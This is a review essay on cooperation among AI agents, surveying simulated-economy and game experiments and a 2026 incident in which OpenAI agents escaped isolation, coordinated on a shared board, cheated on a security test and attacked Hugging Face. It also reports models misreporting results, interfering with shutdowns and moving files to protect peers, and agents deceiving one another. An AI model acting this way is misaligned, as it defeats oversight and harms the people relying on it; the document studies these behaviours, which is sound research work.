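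Models that formed relationships also talked more. In one comparison during the first job, agents running GLM-5.3 sent private messages in 62% of rounds, compared with 46% for Kimi K3 and 13% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The newer flagships may be better at seeing the value of a lasting arrangement, or their training may have made them more inclined to propose one. SCARCE cannot distinguish between these explanations.

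The agents in each group also seem to have run on the same model. Similar reasoning may have led Mori and Johnson's agents to overload their system, but it may help copies of the same model agree on a tie-break. Kumar and colleagues have not yet tested mixed groups. They warn that if stronger agents form coalitions that cheaper ones cannot join, users of the cheaper agents could lose out.

### What memory contributes

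Kumar and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to test whether these arrangements depend on memory, as game theory predicts. Some agents remembered only the current round of negotiation, while others kept a record for the whole job or across several jobs.

| Behaviour (GLM-5.3) | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition formation | 27% of rounds | 0 |
| Reciprocity | 18% | 0 |
| Loyalty to a coalition | 6% | 0 |
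| Reputation | 6% | 0 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that agents make such arrangements only when they expect a later benefit. The wording of the prompts probably accounts for part of the result. The researchers told agents that had no record of earlier rounds not to claim, imply or act as though anyone had said anything before, which by itself would discourage them from citing a debt or a reputation. But the prompts did not forbid new offers, so the fact that no coalitions formed at all does fit the theory.

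The agents' memory was also selective. As the record grew, a language model summarised the older rounds for each agent. The researchers instructed it to keep conditional promises almost word for word, along with any rule the group had adopted for settling ties. They had therefore already done much of the record-keeping that Seryakov expects agents to arrange for themselves.

Memory alone was evidently not enough for agents to form relationships, since the cheaper models had it too and formed almost none. Agents in *TerraLingua* still shared some energy when they could not read one another's notes. It makes sense that coalitions are more sensitive to memory than gifts of food or energy are, because a gift helps at once while a coalition depends on what happens later.

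Memory can also turn agents against a deal if they remember that keeping past promises did not benefit them. After each job, every agent received a report on its own performance. In a later job, one GLM-5.2 agent reminded another that, according to both their reports, they had missed deadlines because of "rotation deals and late positions".

### Bidding wars and unequal access

The relationships tended to weaken over a run as agents raised their bids, which can change who goes first but can't add machine time. From the first quarter of a run to the last, the median winning bid rose from 350 to 625 credits with GLM-5.3, from 300 to 875 with Kimi K3 and from 750 to 1,000 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

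Two features of the design may have encouraged this. Credits expired at the end of each job, so agents had no reason to save them for the next one. The instructions also required the reports to count only a finished job as a success and to list strategies to avoid. No model finished a program in the first job, so even a helpful deal could end up on that list. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the reports may have caused part of the decline.

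When agents could revise their bids during a negotiation, the share of rounds in which they made or cited rules rose from 33% in the first job to 73% in the third, but it fell from 48% to 37% when bids were fixed. Kumar and colleagues suggest that agents turned to established rules because constant renegotiation brought them little. If so, a rule can save effort, as Seryakov's argument requires, even though negotiation in this experiment did not use up the agents' time.

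Some coalitions were exclusionary, which Kumar and colleagues defined as an agent favouring its partner over rivals with similar requests and circumstances. This happened in 6% of rounds with GLM-5.2, 3% with Kimi K3 and 2% with Claude Opus 5. In rare cases, a GLM-5.2 agent gave two others inconsistent information in separate private conversations to stop them from coordinating.

Such deals can benefit two agents at the expense of the other three. They also commit users to things they never approved. A user may miss a deadline because their agent gave up an early turn to return a favour the user knew nothing about.

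Even a fair rule can waste the shared resource. In round 31 of the Kimi K3 run, two agents tied again at 1,000 credits. One needed 120 seconds and had about 225 left before its deadline, while the other needed 150 and had 152 left. Under the group's list, the shorter turn went first, which would leave the agent that needed 150 seconds with about 32. In the opposite order, that agent would get all 150 seconds and the other would get 75, for a total of 225 useful seconds instead of 152.

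The agent that stood to lose asked for an exception to the convention. Its rival replied, "A convention that only binds when it favors you isn't a convention." The reply was reasonable, because agents cannot rely on a rule that changes whenever one of them objects. But a central scheduler that knew both deadlines could have chosen the better order without negotiation.

SCARCE shows that some agents make rules about a scarce resource, but not whether those rules save any of it. Kumar and colleagues state that they have not established whether the rules improve or worsen results for the group. To find out, they would need to relate the rules to missed deadlines, progress and the distribution of machine time, and compare the agents with a central scheduler.

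### Agents that write constitutions

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave agents societies to govern. It ran five worlds of ten agents each for 15 days. Four worlds each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Agents lost energy constantly and died if they ran out. To recharge, they needed credits, which they earned by presenting their achievements and winning votes from the other agents.

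| World | Agents alive after 15 days | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 |

In the Claude world, agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity, a standard for testing public claims and a system of reputation scores. Akkil and colleagues call this spontaneous, but the worlds began with a constitution of five articles, a town hall and a rule that proposals needed 70% support. The constitution already required agents to vote and to give evidence for any claim of discovery.

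The prompts also gave some agents specific aims. The agent that proposed the inactivity tax had instructions to push for "taxes, bounties, penalties, redistribution" and to seek an economy in which doing nothing is expensive. Another agent's role was to create rituals and traditions, so these measures were largely assigned.

However, the same prompts led to no new articles in the Grok and GPT-5-mini worlds, so the prompts alone were not enough to produce them. According to *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's announcement of the results, the Grok agents committed 183 crimes in about four days before their world ended. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two but neglected their own survival, and all died within a week. These figures come from one run per world, though Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs had broadly the same results.

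Writing rules did not make agents honest. The Claude agents committed no thefts or violence, yet their world had more confirmed deception than any other. Their society had the most rules against free riding, but in 18 messages agents engaged in a form of it by claiming to have no credits and asking others for help when the records showed they had some left. These messages come from only a few episodes, because the same claim sent to five agents counts five times.

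Akkil and colleagues also found that agents talked about deals far more often than they completed them. The Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes, but the records confirm only two completed trades across all five worlds. In one of those trades, the recipient later returned the credits. Counts based only on what agents write, as in SCARCE, may therefore overstate how many arrangements take effect.

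A smaller project shows how quickly such a society can use up its resources. Huynh The Dong Tran put 23 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a world with a scarce currency called Spark, which gradually lost its value. Over 150 cycles, the agents developed a constitutional government with protections for minorities, passed four amendments and produced 842 cultural works. Then taking part in these institutions became unaffordable, and 18 agents went dormant.

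The agents ran out of currency and went dormant because they kept spending. The loss of value alone could not have made them dormant, because the program rounded each loss down to a whole number. If a currency lost 5% each cycle, for example, a balance of 19 would lose 0.95, which rounds down to zero. In Tran's analysis, the only stable outcome for self-interested agents is for all of them to rest.

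That outcome resembles Seryakov's local minimum, but Tran's agents left it and built institutions, even though their world could not support them. Agents that optimised strictly for energy would have rested from the start. This was a single run with one model, so it shows that such a collapse can happen but not how often it would.

### What the agents added

In all these worlds, designers built part of each institution and agents filled in the rest.

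| Study | What the environment supplied | What the agents added |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Shang | Paid tasks, energy accounts, transfers, elections, power to assign tasks | Rescues, loans, promises of tasks, votes exchanged for tasks |
| Kumar and colleagues | Auction, votes on the schedule, private messages, a record of promises and rules | Orders for settling ties, turn-taking, debts, coalitions |
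| Akkil and colleagues | First constitution, voting rule, roles, credits, memory | Further articles in three of the five worlds |
| Tran | Scarce currency that loses value | Constitutional protections, social networks, cultural works |

The clearest emergent institutions are the tie-break orders and the continuing turn-taking arrangements in SCARCE. Agents chose these without being told to and applied them in later rounds, sometimes against their own immediate interest. Most of the deals from *AI Agent Economics* in the last column are not institutions, because they did not outlast the exchange that produced them. The borrower repaid a loan within a day, and a vote exchanged for a task was settled at the next assignment.

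These rules also took very little effort to create, since one agent could propose a tie-break in a single message and the others only had to adopt it. The designers provided most of the parts of an institution that are harder to build, such as accounts, secure payments, lasting records and enforcement. An experiment in which agents had to use their own energy to build a payment system would be a much harder test of Seryakov's prediction.

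*Emergence World* came closest to offering such an opportunity. Its agents could write new tools, and once a tool had passed a vote and a code review, every agent could use it. The agents added 59 articles to their constitutions but introduced only two tools, which they used nine times in all.

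## Cooperation without an incentive, and failure to cooperate when it is free

Some language models cooperate even when it neither helps them finish their tasks nor saves energy, and some fail to cooperate when helping uses no energy and everyone has the same goal. Neither behaviour is what we would expect from agents that cooperated only to finish their tasks and save energy.

### Help that costs nothing

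*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a simulation in which agents lose nothing by helping one another. Ten copies of one model spend 20 rounds working for an imaginary company. Each starts with its own share of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget. An agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four randomly chosen pieces, so it has to get most of them from others. A public directory shows who holds what. Agents can request and send as many pieces as they like, and they keep a copy of whatever they send.

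The prompt instructs every agent to maximise the company's total revenue and to cooperate. An agent earns $10,000 in revenue for each task it completes, and sending information does not change its revenue. A selfish agent that expected no favours in return would therefore have no reason to help or to refuse, while an agent that followed the prompt would answer every request.

An agent needs one round to collect the pieces for a task and can submit it in the next. In 20 rounds, ten agents with two tasks each at a time can therefore finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A simple program that always asked, sent and submitted finished 204. The table shows how many tasks the language models finished as a percentage of that number. The last column shows how their output changed when agents earned $1,000 for each piece they sent.

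| Model | Normal rules | Program makes all requests | Program grants all requests | Change with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | −5% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | +20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | +47% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | +75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | +10% |
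| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | +191% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | +20% |

More capable models did not reliably do better. OpenAI's o3 finished a third as many tasks as the weaker o3-mini. Yadav and colleagues measured capability by users' ratings of the models' answers and found a correlation of 0.16 with the number of finished tasks. But eight models are too few to rule out a fairly strong positive or negative correlation.

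The middle columns help explain the failures. When a program granted every request, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini came close to the maximum, so they could do the work. When a program made the requests and the agents had to answer them, all three stayed below 20%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models withheld information. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, answered requests well but was poor at making them.

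The agents' private notes support this diagnosis for o3. In 39% of its notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it to bargain, and it described one piece as "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote this way. Seryakov expects agents that need to save energy to trade results. But the o3 agents started bargaining even though nothing was scarce, and the group would have finished more tasks if they had given the information away.

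Unwillingness to help is a doubtful diagnosis for o3-mini. It answered 95% of requests under normal rules and almost never wrote about withholding. It also did much worse when the program made the requests, which unwillingness would not explain. The program may have sent more requests than the agents could handle.

Even o3 often failed to submit tasks once it had all the pieces. With the bonus, its output nearly tripled, from 34 tasks to 100. The share of requests it answered rose only from 60% to 69%, but the share of tasks it submitted once it had all the pieces rose from 45% to 77%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from agents finishing their own work. GPT-5-mini gained more from a three-step instruction to ask, send and submit than from the bonus.

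Larger groups made coordination harder. With 20 agents, the program finished about 400 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 293, up from 161 with ten agents, but DeepSeek-R1 finished no more than it had with ten.

Agents may fail to share even when sharing is free and their instructions call for it, so the energy used by messages isn't the only obstacle to cooperation. A small payment can help some models while making little difference to others.

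### Protecting another model against instructions

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which helping another agent interferes with the task. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes the set-up, in which one model at a fictional company assessed another model's work or managed the server where that model was stored. If the first model followed its instructions, the company would shut down or delete the other. Nobody asked it to prevent this. It learned from a company file, its prompt or a stored memory how well the two had worked together before.

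All eight models sometimes protected another model. They misreported its results, interfered with its shutdown or moved its files, and some behaved differently when they thought nobody was watching. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown in 99.7% of trials when the two models had worked well together, and that Gemini 3 Pro moved the other model's files in up to 97%. These rates are among the highest for any model and scenario, so they are a poor guide to typical behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly and refused tasks that would lead to a shutdown.

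Neither task completion nor energy efficiency explains this behaviour, because the models worked against their assigned tasks and nothing in the scenarios let them save energy by doing so. The models protected partners with a good record more often, which could reflect a selfish interest in keeping a useful partner, but they also protected partners that had been uncooperative.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on LessWrong, supports the main finding but not the exact rates. It covered five of the models, with 50 trials for each combination of model, scenario and work history. Protection again generally increased when the partner had a better record. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash.

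Researchers disagree about what the behaviour means. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*, John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai points out that the models learned from human data and that "humans are protective by default", which would make the behaviour a learned social habit. Potter and colleagues also consider role-play, in which a model continues a familiar story about loyal colleagues, and safety training that leads models to treat a shutdown as a harm. They don't claim that the models want to save one another, and Axios quotes Potter as saying that the behaviour's name describes "the outcome" rather than a motive.

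In the replication, the researchers replaced the AI partner with a human employee who would lose their job, and kept the work history the same. Across four models, they found no significant difference in how often the models protected the human and the AI. This result makes special loyalty among AI systems unlikely. It is consistent with both a habit of sparing colleagues and a general reluctance to cause harm, and it doesn't rule out role-play.

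The prompts may also have produced the behaviour. Google DeepMind researchers found that models almost stopped trying to save themselves when prompts no longer stressed the importance of their goal. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley and Santa Cruz research, told Kahn that the prompts in that study contained no such language. But they did describe the models' working relationship, including a trust score out of ten, which may have suggested that loyalty mattered. The models may also have identified the scenarios as tests. The replication used the same scenarios, so it can't settle either question.

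### Agreeing for no reward

Both experiments gave the models a job, but De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2026), in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, gave their agents no job or reward and tested whether they would still agree. An earlier version, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), describes the full method. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless options, the letter k or z, and the group is split evenly between them. One agent at a time then sees a list of the others' choices and chooses again. The agents have no memory, and the prompt never asks them to agree.

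In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, after at most about ten choices per agent. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For nine of the ten models tested, one formula closely describes the choices:

chance of choosing k = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × m)].

Here m is the number of agents that favour k minus the number that favour z, divided by the group size. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly a model follows the majority.

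Suppose 30 agents favour k and 20 favour z, so m is 0.2. If β is 0, the next agent chooses at random. If β is 1, it chooses k about 60% of the time, which matches k's current share. If β is 3, it chooses k 77% of the time, so a small lead tends to grow until everyone agrees.

Full agreement requires β to be above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so each model has a group size beyond which its agents are unlikely to agree in any reasonable time. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

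An inability to count does not explain why the weaker models failed. When De Marzo and colleagues asked for the most common letter in a nearly balanced list of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo only 75%. The social setting therefore seems to matter. The main prompt called the other agents "friends", but the most capable models behaved similarly under most of the other wordings, including some that said "people". Llama 3 70B behaved very differently under two of the five.

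Following the majority can help agents choose a common notice board or adopt a convention. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo calls it "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself". An agent gives up nothing by choosing k instead of z, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would follow a majority in sharing work if they had to give something up to do so. If most agents work alone, the same tendency might keep them in Seryakov's local minimum.

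Dolan also describes two follow-up studies on the risks of conformity. In one, models that answered simple visual questions perfectly on their own often gave wrong answers after seeing a group do so. In the other, a few agents that stubbornly supported a position could persuade a whole population to adopt it, and the population kept that position after those agents left.

### Where a social disposition could come from

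Human writing is an obvious source of habits such as sparing a colleague or joining a majority. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model learns to simulate many characters when it first trains on text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. If they are right, an agent may help others because the assistant character would, even when helping does nothing for the agent's own task.

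Later training may matter especially for cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) attributes models' similar skill at competitive games to the knowledge their training texts share, and their differences in cooperation to each company's later training. Such differences in training would help explain why the eight models in Yadav and colleagues' experiment behaved so differently.

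Other evidence points to the earlier stage. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that Llama-3-8B tended to cooperate more before it had learned to follow instructions. In *Peer preservation in LLMs*, the small model OLMo-3-7B protected its partner about equally often after each of three stages of later training, although the form of protection changed. The version that had learned only from text couldn't use the necessary tools, so the experiment can't show whether the model already had this tendency before the later training.

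Human text can explain almost any behaviour, which weakens it as an explanation. People write about hard bargaining as well as loyalty, so it could account for both o3's hoarding and Gemini's protectiveness. To test the idea, researchers need to change what a model learns and predict how its behaviour will change.

In *Shall We Team Up*, an early report of unprompted cooperation among competitors, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) instead tried to exclude the influence of training. They did not count cooperation as spontaneous if it came from prior knowledge or safety training, and they avoided suggestive words such as "price war" in their prompts.

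In one experiment, two GPT-4 agents ran competing firms. The competitive price was 6, and a single owner of both firms would have charged 8. Without communication, the agents' prices settled at around 7 after 400 rounds. When they could talk freely, they agreed on prices and ended up close to 8. Wu and colleagues argue from the slow rise in prices that the agents learned from experience, because agents that relied on prior knowledge would have sought the best price early on.

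The slow rise is weak evidence for that. An agent that already knew about price-fixing would still need time to discover the best price and whether its rival would cooperate. Higher prices also earned both firms more, so the experiment is consistent with the view that agents cooperate when they benefit from it. Wu and colleagues accept that some model behaviours come from human data.

### Telling dispositions from incentives

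An agent may be inclined to help and still help more when it expects something in return, so evidence of a disposition to help doesn't show that incentives are irrelevant. In Zhang and Shang's worlds, agents kept rescuing one another without being told to survive, but they nearly stopped transferring energy when running out of it had no consequences.

*Social Priors* (2026) separates the effect of training from that of a partner's record by giving models either prosocial or antisocial training and then varying their partners' records. The models played a trust game, in which one player sends money, the amount grows, and the other player decides how much to return. When paired with an unfamiliar person who had no record, the antisocial version of OLMo sent $1.10 on average, the original model $2.30 and the prosocial version $3.40.

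Experience closed this gap for some partners. When a partner described as a device had returned money fairly in ten exchanges, prosocial and antisocial models sent nearly the same amount, $8.90 and $9.00. When the partner was an AI assistant's user with an equally good record, prosocial models sent about $8.60 and antisocial models $3.70. Training therefore affected both how the models treated strangers and how much their behaviour changed after good treatment.

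*The Memory Curse* (2026) tested models in repeated games, varying how many earlier rounds they could recall. In the prisoner's dilemma, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in practically every round, however many they could recall. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it could recall one round and 25% when it could recall 80. In SCARCE, by contrast, agents formed coalitions only when they had a memory. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that more reasoning can also reduce cooperation in games where players contribute to a common fund, possibly because it helps a model work out that it would gain by contributing less.

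One way to separate dispositions from incentives more cleanly is to tell agents which meeting will be their last. An agent that cooperates only for later benefits should stop cooperating at that meeting, while one that values cooperation for its own sake should continue. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* uses the end of repeated games in this way.

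Researchers could also vary the energy an agent uses to help and the energy it saves in return, while keeping its training and prompt the same. Suppose an agent helps in 60% of cases when it gets nothing back and in 90% when helping saves it energy. The 60% reflects its disposition, and the extra 30 percentage points reflect the incentive. Repeating this with models trained differently would show whether training changes how often they help without an incentive, how much they respond to one, or both.

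Even when agents respond to incentives, they may be following a habit learned from human writing, which often discusses repaying favours. The most informative cases are therefore those where the action that follows a familiar social rule differs from the one with the highest payoff. In Downes and colleagues' pilot, for example, some agents held back from a shared stock and went bankrupt.

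## Agents that organised themselves in real computer systems

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They divided up work, accepted assignments and made rules, although nobody had asked them to cooperate. Unlike the experiments described so far, this case, which partly prompted SCARCE, was not designed to study cooperation.

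The agents were taking a computer security test of 898 tasks. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They broke out of their isolation, tried to cheat on the test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including the agents' private reasoning.

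### From a request for help to a chain of assignments

Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked other agents for ideas. It had noticed that they were using the same internal system and that it could leave messages there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what had become a shared message board. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, though many of the others may never have found the board.

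Many messages were so terse that an outsider would have struggled to follow them, but other agents seemed to understand them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models, working on the same or similar tasks. Agents from different companies would probably have to explain more.

Some agents had identical tasks, called one another "exact duplicates" and formed teams. About ten hours after the board started, a newcomer introduced itself to the founder as a duplicate with a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent the newcomer its notes so it could carry on, and the newcomer skipped a check that its predecessor had already made. Seryakov's argument relies on this kind of saving.

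The newcomer then decided to delegate and became the board's main coordinator. It sent roughly 20% of all assignments on 9 July, but only about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator, but the sample is small and the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares the case with human behaviour in disasters and cautions that the evidence does not show that any agent could enforce an assignment.

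### Rules that the agents made

Within days, the agents had developed several conventions for communicating and for protecting shared work. The table shows how many entries used each one by the end of 13 July. One entry can appear in several rows.

| Convention | Purpose | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the sender or recipient in a reply | To let agents hold a conversation | 24,778 |
| Mailboxes | To collect messages for one agent or topic | 19,504 |
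| Coordination words such as HOLD and VETO | To claim work, or to pause or stop an action | 3,810 |
| Signatures | To prove who wrote a message | 429 |

Agents began creating mailboxes because the board had become burdensome to read. By the evening of 9 July, a plain list of its entries took up 14 megabytes. One agent created a mailbox and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent, apparently independently, had the same idea and invited others to leave their replies in one place. A partner with the same task did so, and the practice spread. One agent that copied the idea eventually had 124 entries in its mailbox.

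Nobody responded to the first mailbox, the same obstacle that new signals faced among the robots. Both agents had announced their mailboxes, so luck or an interested partner may explain why only the second got a response.

Agents used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposed action. They often followed these conventions sensibly. In one team, only the owner of a shared file could replace it. When the file disappeared and the owner did not answer, a teammate with a copy hesitated to break the rule. It recalled how another agent had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, heard no objection and restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

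The same rules sometimes failed to restrain the agents. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto on a risky proposal and went ahead when none came. Other agents overwrote work despite a HOLD. OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that another had ignored requests to pause and was blocking its group's queue.

Agents began signing their messages on 13 July, after one admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name. Within two and a half hours, 19 agents had published keys that others could use to check their messages. Not every agent checked, and one seems to have acted on a signed message after deciding that the signature looked right.

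These are some of the clearest emergent institutions in the evidence. The agents built their own records and means of identifying each other, which designers supplied in most of the simulated societies. Agents that found the board after 13 July also adopted the signing convention, so it outlasted its first users. However, neither account of the case mentions a currency or a system of ratings, which Seryakov also expects agents to develop.

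### Why free riding was rare

Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents on the board free riding by working only on their own tasks while urging the rest to solve problems that affected everyone. Selfish agents should prefer to leave shared work to others in this way. A small fraction of agents did keep to their own tasks, and agents preferred work that also helped them, but they often joined a shared project without much thought about what they would get out of it.

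Agents mostly gave their discoveries away with no clear benefit to their own tasks. Explicit trades were a very small part of the activity. In one, an agent offered to run a program for another agent if the other did the same.

This is hard to explain by self-interest alone. Seryakov expected agents to share results only in return for something. The usual protections against cheats were also weak. Any agent that found the board could read it without contributing. Agents could also post under another's name until the signatures appeared, which was after activity had peaked.

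However, these agents may have lost very little by helping. Neither account mentions a reward for saving tokens. The budgets were ceilings, so unused tokens were worthless to an agent once its run ended. An agent with an impossible task also had little better to do with its tokens than look for a solution that would work for everyone. Unlike the agents in the volunteer's dilemma, these agents had no reason to save energy by waiting for someone else to act. Their willingness to work is therefore weak evidence about agents that optimise for energy as well as task completion.

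Some agents gave up more than tokens for the shared projects, which depended on tests that could ruin the chances of the agent that ran them. Sometimes the results would arrive only after that agent had stopped. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs. After one of them fell silent, others warned everyone not to repeat its test.

Many volunteers had little to lose. The coordinator told recruiters to look for agents near the end of their budgets, and others volunteered because they believed they could no longer pass. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, was told to go ahead, and reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." These agents resemble those in *TerraLingua* that gave away their energy just before they died of old age.

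Some agents still put their own interests first. The agent that first proposed one type of risky test removed its own version minutes before handing in its work, because it judged the risk to its task too great for the small benefit to others. Another agent promised to run a test and then tried to put it off for two hours. A third pressed the second to keep its word, arguing that the second had no chance of passing anyway and that the result could save hundreds of others. In its reasoning, the second agent mentioned both fairness and the value of the result, and it appears to have run the test.

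The investigators also had AI agents label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn how the test was scored | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| To help other agents or return a favour | 21 |

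Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels. If they are roughly right, nearly every agent gave an expected benefit to its own task as a reason, and about a fifth also gave social reasons.

### Instructions, tools and training

The July case clearly meets the first of the three conditions for spontaneous cooperation, because nobody instructed the agents to cooperate. One agent noted in its reasoning that its task did not tell it to help others. OpenAI had also given the agents no tool for talking to one another and had tried to keep them isolated, so it had not built cooperation into the test.

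Many agents clearly used the board because they were trying to finish their tasks. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. On average, a task in that group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. OpenAI concludes that the agents had "powerful incentives to communicate", because they could keep notes, build on one another's discoveries and pool their computing power. This is close to Seryakov's argument, though OpenAI's point is about pooling computing power rather than saving it.

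The agents may, however, have been rewarded for this behaviour. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says it trains its models to work in teams, using an official tool to delegate work and exchange information. In rare cases during training, agents without this tool found other ways to communicate. On 12 May, for example, an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note asking others to upload it. OpenAI believes that such behaviour grew out of the teamwork training and that further training reinforced it. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

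The research model behind most of the July activity had trained while an earlier message board existed. OpenAI erased that board when it rebuilt the affected system in early July. Agents started a new one within days, using a different method, so they may have learned during training that such boards were possible and useful.

Under OpenAI's explanation, the agents may still have learned to communicate because it helped them finish tasks, much as the blank-slate agents on the grid learned to farm. An agent that gets a missing file from another can finish a task it would otherwise fail, and so earn a reward in training. But unlike the agents on the grid, OpenAI's agents had already learned from human text and had trained in teamwork. If OpenAI is right, the July cooperation was only partly spontaneous, even though nobody planned it.

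### A great deal of effort for no gain

Many of the agents' records ran to millions of tokens, and some agents worked for days. OpenAI had given them a range of computation budgets, some far beyond those available in its products, to measure the most its models could do. Agents that used more reasoning were more likely to take part in the message board. This may be partly because agents that work longer have more chances to come across the board.

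Yet the effort did not improve the agents' scores. Most had already found the answer to their task by cheating, and the scoring system would have accepted it. But some had read a public description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found the answer. This belief spread through the board, and hundreds of agents worked for days to get around a check that OpenAI's version did not include.

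Shared information saved agents from repeating one another's work, but it also let one mistake misdirect a large group, as in some of the debates Sajjadi Mohammadabadi studied. A cautious agent that posted a false belief on Seryakov's shared record could waste far more energy than if it worked alone.

The group achieved some things that a lone agent probably could not have. In particular, when a test ended the run of the agent that carried it out, the result still reached the other agents, and they could learn from it. But Wijk and colleagues found it hard to tell how much of the coordination advanced the agents' goals and how much distracted them. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down, so the investigators could not see how their projects would have ended.

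### How reliable the record is

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received more material than people could read in that time, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records, trace messages and summarise what had happened. About 5% of the agents under investigation ran on the same model.

These AI analysts made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, so they may have described its reasoning too charitably or made the coordination look more impressive than it was. The investigators could not rule out that the analysts had deliberately misled them. The investigators read many messages and parts of many records themselves, but could not check everything.

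It is much more certain that the agents communicated than why they did. The investigators had a random sample of 100 messages traced, which identified the exact action that wrote each of 93 messages and the likely author of another six. Judgements about altruism and free riding depend far more on how the AI analysts chose and interpreted examples.

The records also cover only agents that had some contact with the board, so they do not show how agents with the same tasks behaved when they never found it. OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication, though the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The greatest limit on identifying causes is that their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so the explanation based on training in teamwork rests on OpenAI's own analysis.

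OpenAI quotes some agents that saw the board, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part. In another exchange, an agent proposed emailing a real person to ask for access to data and invited others to consent or veto. One vetoed the idea as improper, and the first agent obeyed. The agents could therefore restrain each other to some extent, even while doing things that many of them recognised as outside their task.

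### A similar case on a forgotten wiki

Another group of OpenAI agents organised itself on a public website, starting in May 2026. According to Simon, these agents had timed research tasks and were allowed only to read the internet, but they made about 17,000 edits to a German-language programming wiki that had received about 20 in the previous decade. They posted under more than 3,700 names they chose themselves, and shared answers and ways around their restrictions. The number of agents is unknown because one agent could use several names.

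Simon, who works at Microsoft and has studied how people communicate in emergencies, compares both groups to people in disasters. When phones or official channels fail, people gather on whatever channel still works, form groups and make up rules as they go. The agents behaved similarly, and Simon argues that "message board" is too narrow a name for what they built, since it had identities, norms and a temporary hierarchy.

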